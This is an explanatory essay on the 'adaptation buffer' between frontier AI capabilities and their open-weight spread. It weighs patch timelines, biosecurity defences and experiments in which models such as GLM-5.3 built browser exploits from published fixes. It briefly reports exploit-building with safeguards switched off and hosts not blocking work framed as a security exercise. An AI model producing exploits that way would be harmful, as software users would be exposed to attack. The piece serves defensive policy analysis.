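Toner calls the period between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments and companies can lengthen it by delaying the spread, for instance by keeping new frontier models private for some months. They can also forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so that work on defences starts sooner. Some supporters of open models conclude that governments should not try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, but Toner replies that holding back in this way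 does nothing about the danger itself.

On this view, controls on chips, weights and access are valuable mainly because they give people more time to prepare. Four extra months can help a lot, but only if hospitals use that time to secure their computers.

### Ways to adapt

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability while taking its existence and spread as given. Speed limits and safety campaigns did something similar for road deaths. The researchers divide adaptation into three types, depending on whether it acts before a harmful attempt, during it or after it has succeeded:

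| Type | Deceptive emails to a company's staff | Cyberattack on essential services |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: make the attempt harder or riskier | Keep staff contact details private | Agree with other countries to track and prosecute attackers |
| Defence: stop the attempt from succeeding | Train staff and limit access to secret files | Use AI to find and repair flaws |
| Remedy: limit the damage | Plant false documents among the real ones | Give hospitals backup power and practise restarting the grid |

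Remedies help whatever tools an attacker uses. A hospital's generator is just as useful whether the people who cut its power used a downloaded model, a stolen one or no AI.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of forecasting risks, choosing responses, implementing them and measuring whether they work. In one example, DARPA and ARPA-H, two American government research agencies, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread.

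Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI could create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the damage could be permanent. Society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions in far less time. Toner adds that somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

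She replies that indefinite control would also fail, and would require more and more surveillance in the meantime. She doesn't promise that adaptation will be enough, and she is worried about its chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. Bernardi and colleagues likewise want adaptation to accompany controls on models.

This is a strong argument against trying to contain a capability forever. It is weaker against holding one back for another year or two while researchers finish a vaccine, but Toner says her own view is not so different from that. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long each defence takes.

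### A time budget for software flaws

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. Noticing the danger and responding to it use up part of that time:

preparation time left = lag − time to notice the capability − time to build and install a defence

If the result is negative, attackers get the capability before the defence is ready.

One measure of the lag for software flaws is the 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The new capability was public knowledge from the first day, but only defenders with access could use the model to search for flaws. Anthropic first gave access to about 50 organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. It extended the programme to about 150 more on 2 June, 56 days later, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

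Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, gives rough figures for the other steps. After a month, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws. Fixing a serious flaw took two weeks on average. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available, so that users have time to update.

These figures give the following budgets, in days:

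| Situation | Lag | Wait for access | Find the flaw | Write the fix | Install it | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First partners, average fix | 143 | 0 | 30 | 14 | 45 | 54 |
| Organisations invited in June, average fix | 143 | 56 | 30 | 14 | 45 | −2 |
| First partners, 90-day fix | 143 | 0 | 30 | 90 | 45 | −22 |

If the lag falls within AISI's general range of four to seven months, the first partners would have one to four months left. Getting access at the start would have given the second group 56 more days, helping it as much as an eight-week delay to GLM-5.3.

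Many users take longer than the 45 days allowed for installation. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. Companies have good reasons to be slow. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains they often have to test a fix in case it crashes their systems, and that many fixes require them to shut something down.

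The table also assumes that somebody starts work on each flaw immediately. If a lone volunteer receives ten serious reports and spends two weeks on each in turn, the last fix will be ready after 140 days. Almost the whole lag will have passed before any user can install that fix.

### Why biology needs more time

The same calculation looks worse for vaccines. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely used vaccines that December, an extraordinarily fast turnaround of about 11 months. If the lag is four to eight months, as most general measurements suggest, a vaccine that took 11 months would arrive three to seven months after the capability had spread, and people would still have to receive it. An attacker would also need time for laboratory work, which a model's advice doesn't replace, but defenders can't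 count on that delay and may not know which pathogen to prepare for.

They can partly avoid this problem by choosing defences that work against many pathogens. Toner suggests broad-spectrum antivirals, a universal flu vaccine, better disease monitoring, and stockpiles of masks and other protective equipment. She also wants governments to build the capacity to produce vaccines and treatments quickly. All of this work can start before any model has the dangerous ability, so the time to notice in the formula can be negative. A government that began stockpiling a year before that point would have 12 more months to prepare.

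Screening orders for synthetic DNA could be quicker, because it needs no medical breakthrough. Companies that sell custom DNA to laboratories can compare the requested sequences with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. These checks make an attack harder to attempt, whichever model the attacker has used, but they work well only if almost every supplier takes part, since an attacker can look for one that doesn't. Toner points to the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI as an example, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

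Toner wrote in 2025 that the adaptation buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's assessment that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. If she is right, defenders have had well over a year, and work on the slow defences should already be under way.

### What defenders did after Mythos Preview

Firefox is the clearest success. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Other companies also fixed bugs faster. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

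Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 6,202 possible serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that about 91% were real and 62% were serious, so the full list probably contains nearly 3,900 serious flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted 97 fixes among 1,596 reported flaws, or about 6%, but its total appears to include less serious flaws.

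In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws. He called the project "a fantastic PR move" and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details outsiders would need to check its claims. Anthropic says it was still early in the 90-day period, that it had probably missed some fixes, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

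Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate, and the May figures are too early to show how many flaws maintainers eventually fixed. Mozilla's fixes are stronger evidence because Mozilla had to write and ship them. It is also plausible that maintainers were overloaded. Companies using Anthropic's publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to repair their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Their model was weaker than the one the Glasswing partners used, but they had paid staff and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Paying more people to maintain open-source software might therefore achieve more than delaying an open-weight release by a few weeks.

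Governments mostly issued warnings. AISI says the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 prompted international calls for action. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defences. In June, the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios reported at the time that political infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

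Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights about two months after the Five Eyes warning. An organisation that started looking for flaws only after the warning would not have finished before the release, since the steps in the budget above take 89 days even if the fix takes an average amount of time.

Many defenders also did not get early access. One open-source security researcher told Axios that he studied frontier models to learn what attackers might soon be able to do. He worried that restrictions on American models would make it harder for people like him to prepare.

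### When a fix helps the attacker

GLM-5.3 has since roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, according to Anthropic's tests, but it has not matched the newest closed models. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten simulated attacks in a test by the security firm Irregular, while GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 in a similar but not identical test. Defenders with access to the best models still have an advantage, but they can no longer assume that attackers lack a model as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits.

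This makes publishing a fix more dangerous. In open-source software, a fix often becomes public before users receive the update that contains it, and the change can show attackers where the flaw is. Security experts call this delay the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take scarce expertise. In June, Axios reported that Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, and eight more from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is private. Each Windows exploit took about six hours or less. Anthropic found that its publicly available models could also build exploits, though fewer, when it switched off their safeguards.

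By October, people could do this with a downloadable model. In an experiment by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit for each of the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet distributed (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). An attacker could have stolen files and saved passwords from someone who merely visited a malicious web page. The computing cost was about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise.

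The $1,000 leaves out most of what Ament and colleagues spent on the Firefox work, which came to more than $100,000 including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. Divided among six versions, that is at least $17,000 each, which a criminal group could still afford. Attacks on Google Chrome failed despite a similar budget, so the result doesn't apply to every browser. The researchers reported a previously unknown flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. They expect the fix to make similar attacks on Firefox harder. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

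The experiment does show that installing fixes quickly has become more important. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly. Even if every fix went into the next update, a fix published just after an update would wait almost seven days. An attacker who needed 12 to 48 hours to build an exploit would then have five to six and a half days to use it, plus however long each user took to install the update.

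Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to distribute, and moving them from test versions to the main release faster. Developers should also avoid publishing several fixes at once if attackers could combine the flaws. Secrecy is awkward for open-source projects, which depend on outsiders reading their code. It may also offer less protection as models get better at reconstructing source code from finished programs, as Mythos Preview did with Windows.

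The 90-day convention has a similar problem because it assumes that whoever reports a flaw is probably the only person who has found it. The security researcher Himanshu Anand no longer believes this, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. If several people have models that can find the same flaw, a developer who takes the full 90 days gives attackers more time to use it. Attackers already move quickly once a flaw is public. Digital Today reports that they exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, within 20 hours of its disclosure, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, in under ten hours.

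### Evidence of harm and basic precautions

By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model, according to Blog Donweb, a Spanish-language technology blog. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models. The absence of attributed attacks is a fair point against predictions of immediate disaster, but victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

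Many organisations can improve their security without access to a frontier model. Anthropic advises companies to follow the basic controls recommended by the NCSC and the American standards agency NIST, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, choosing secure default settings and keeping complete logs. These measures help even when a fix arrives late.
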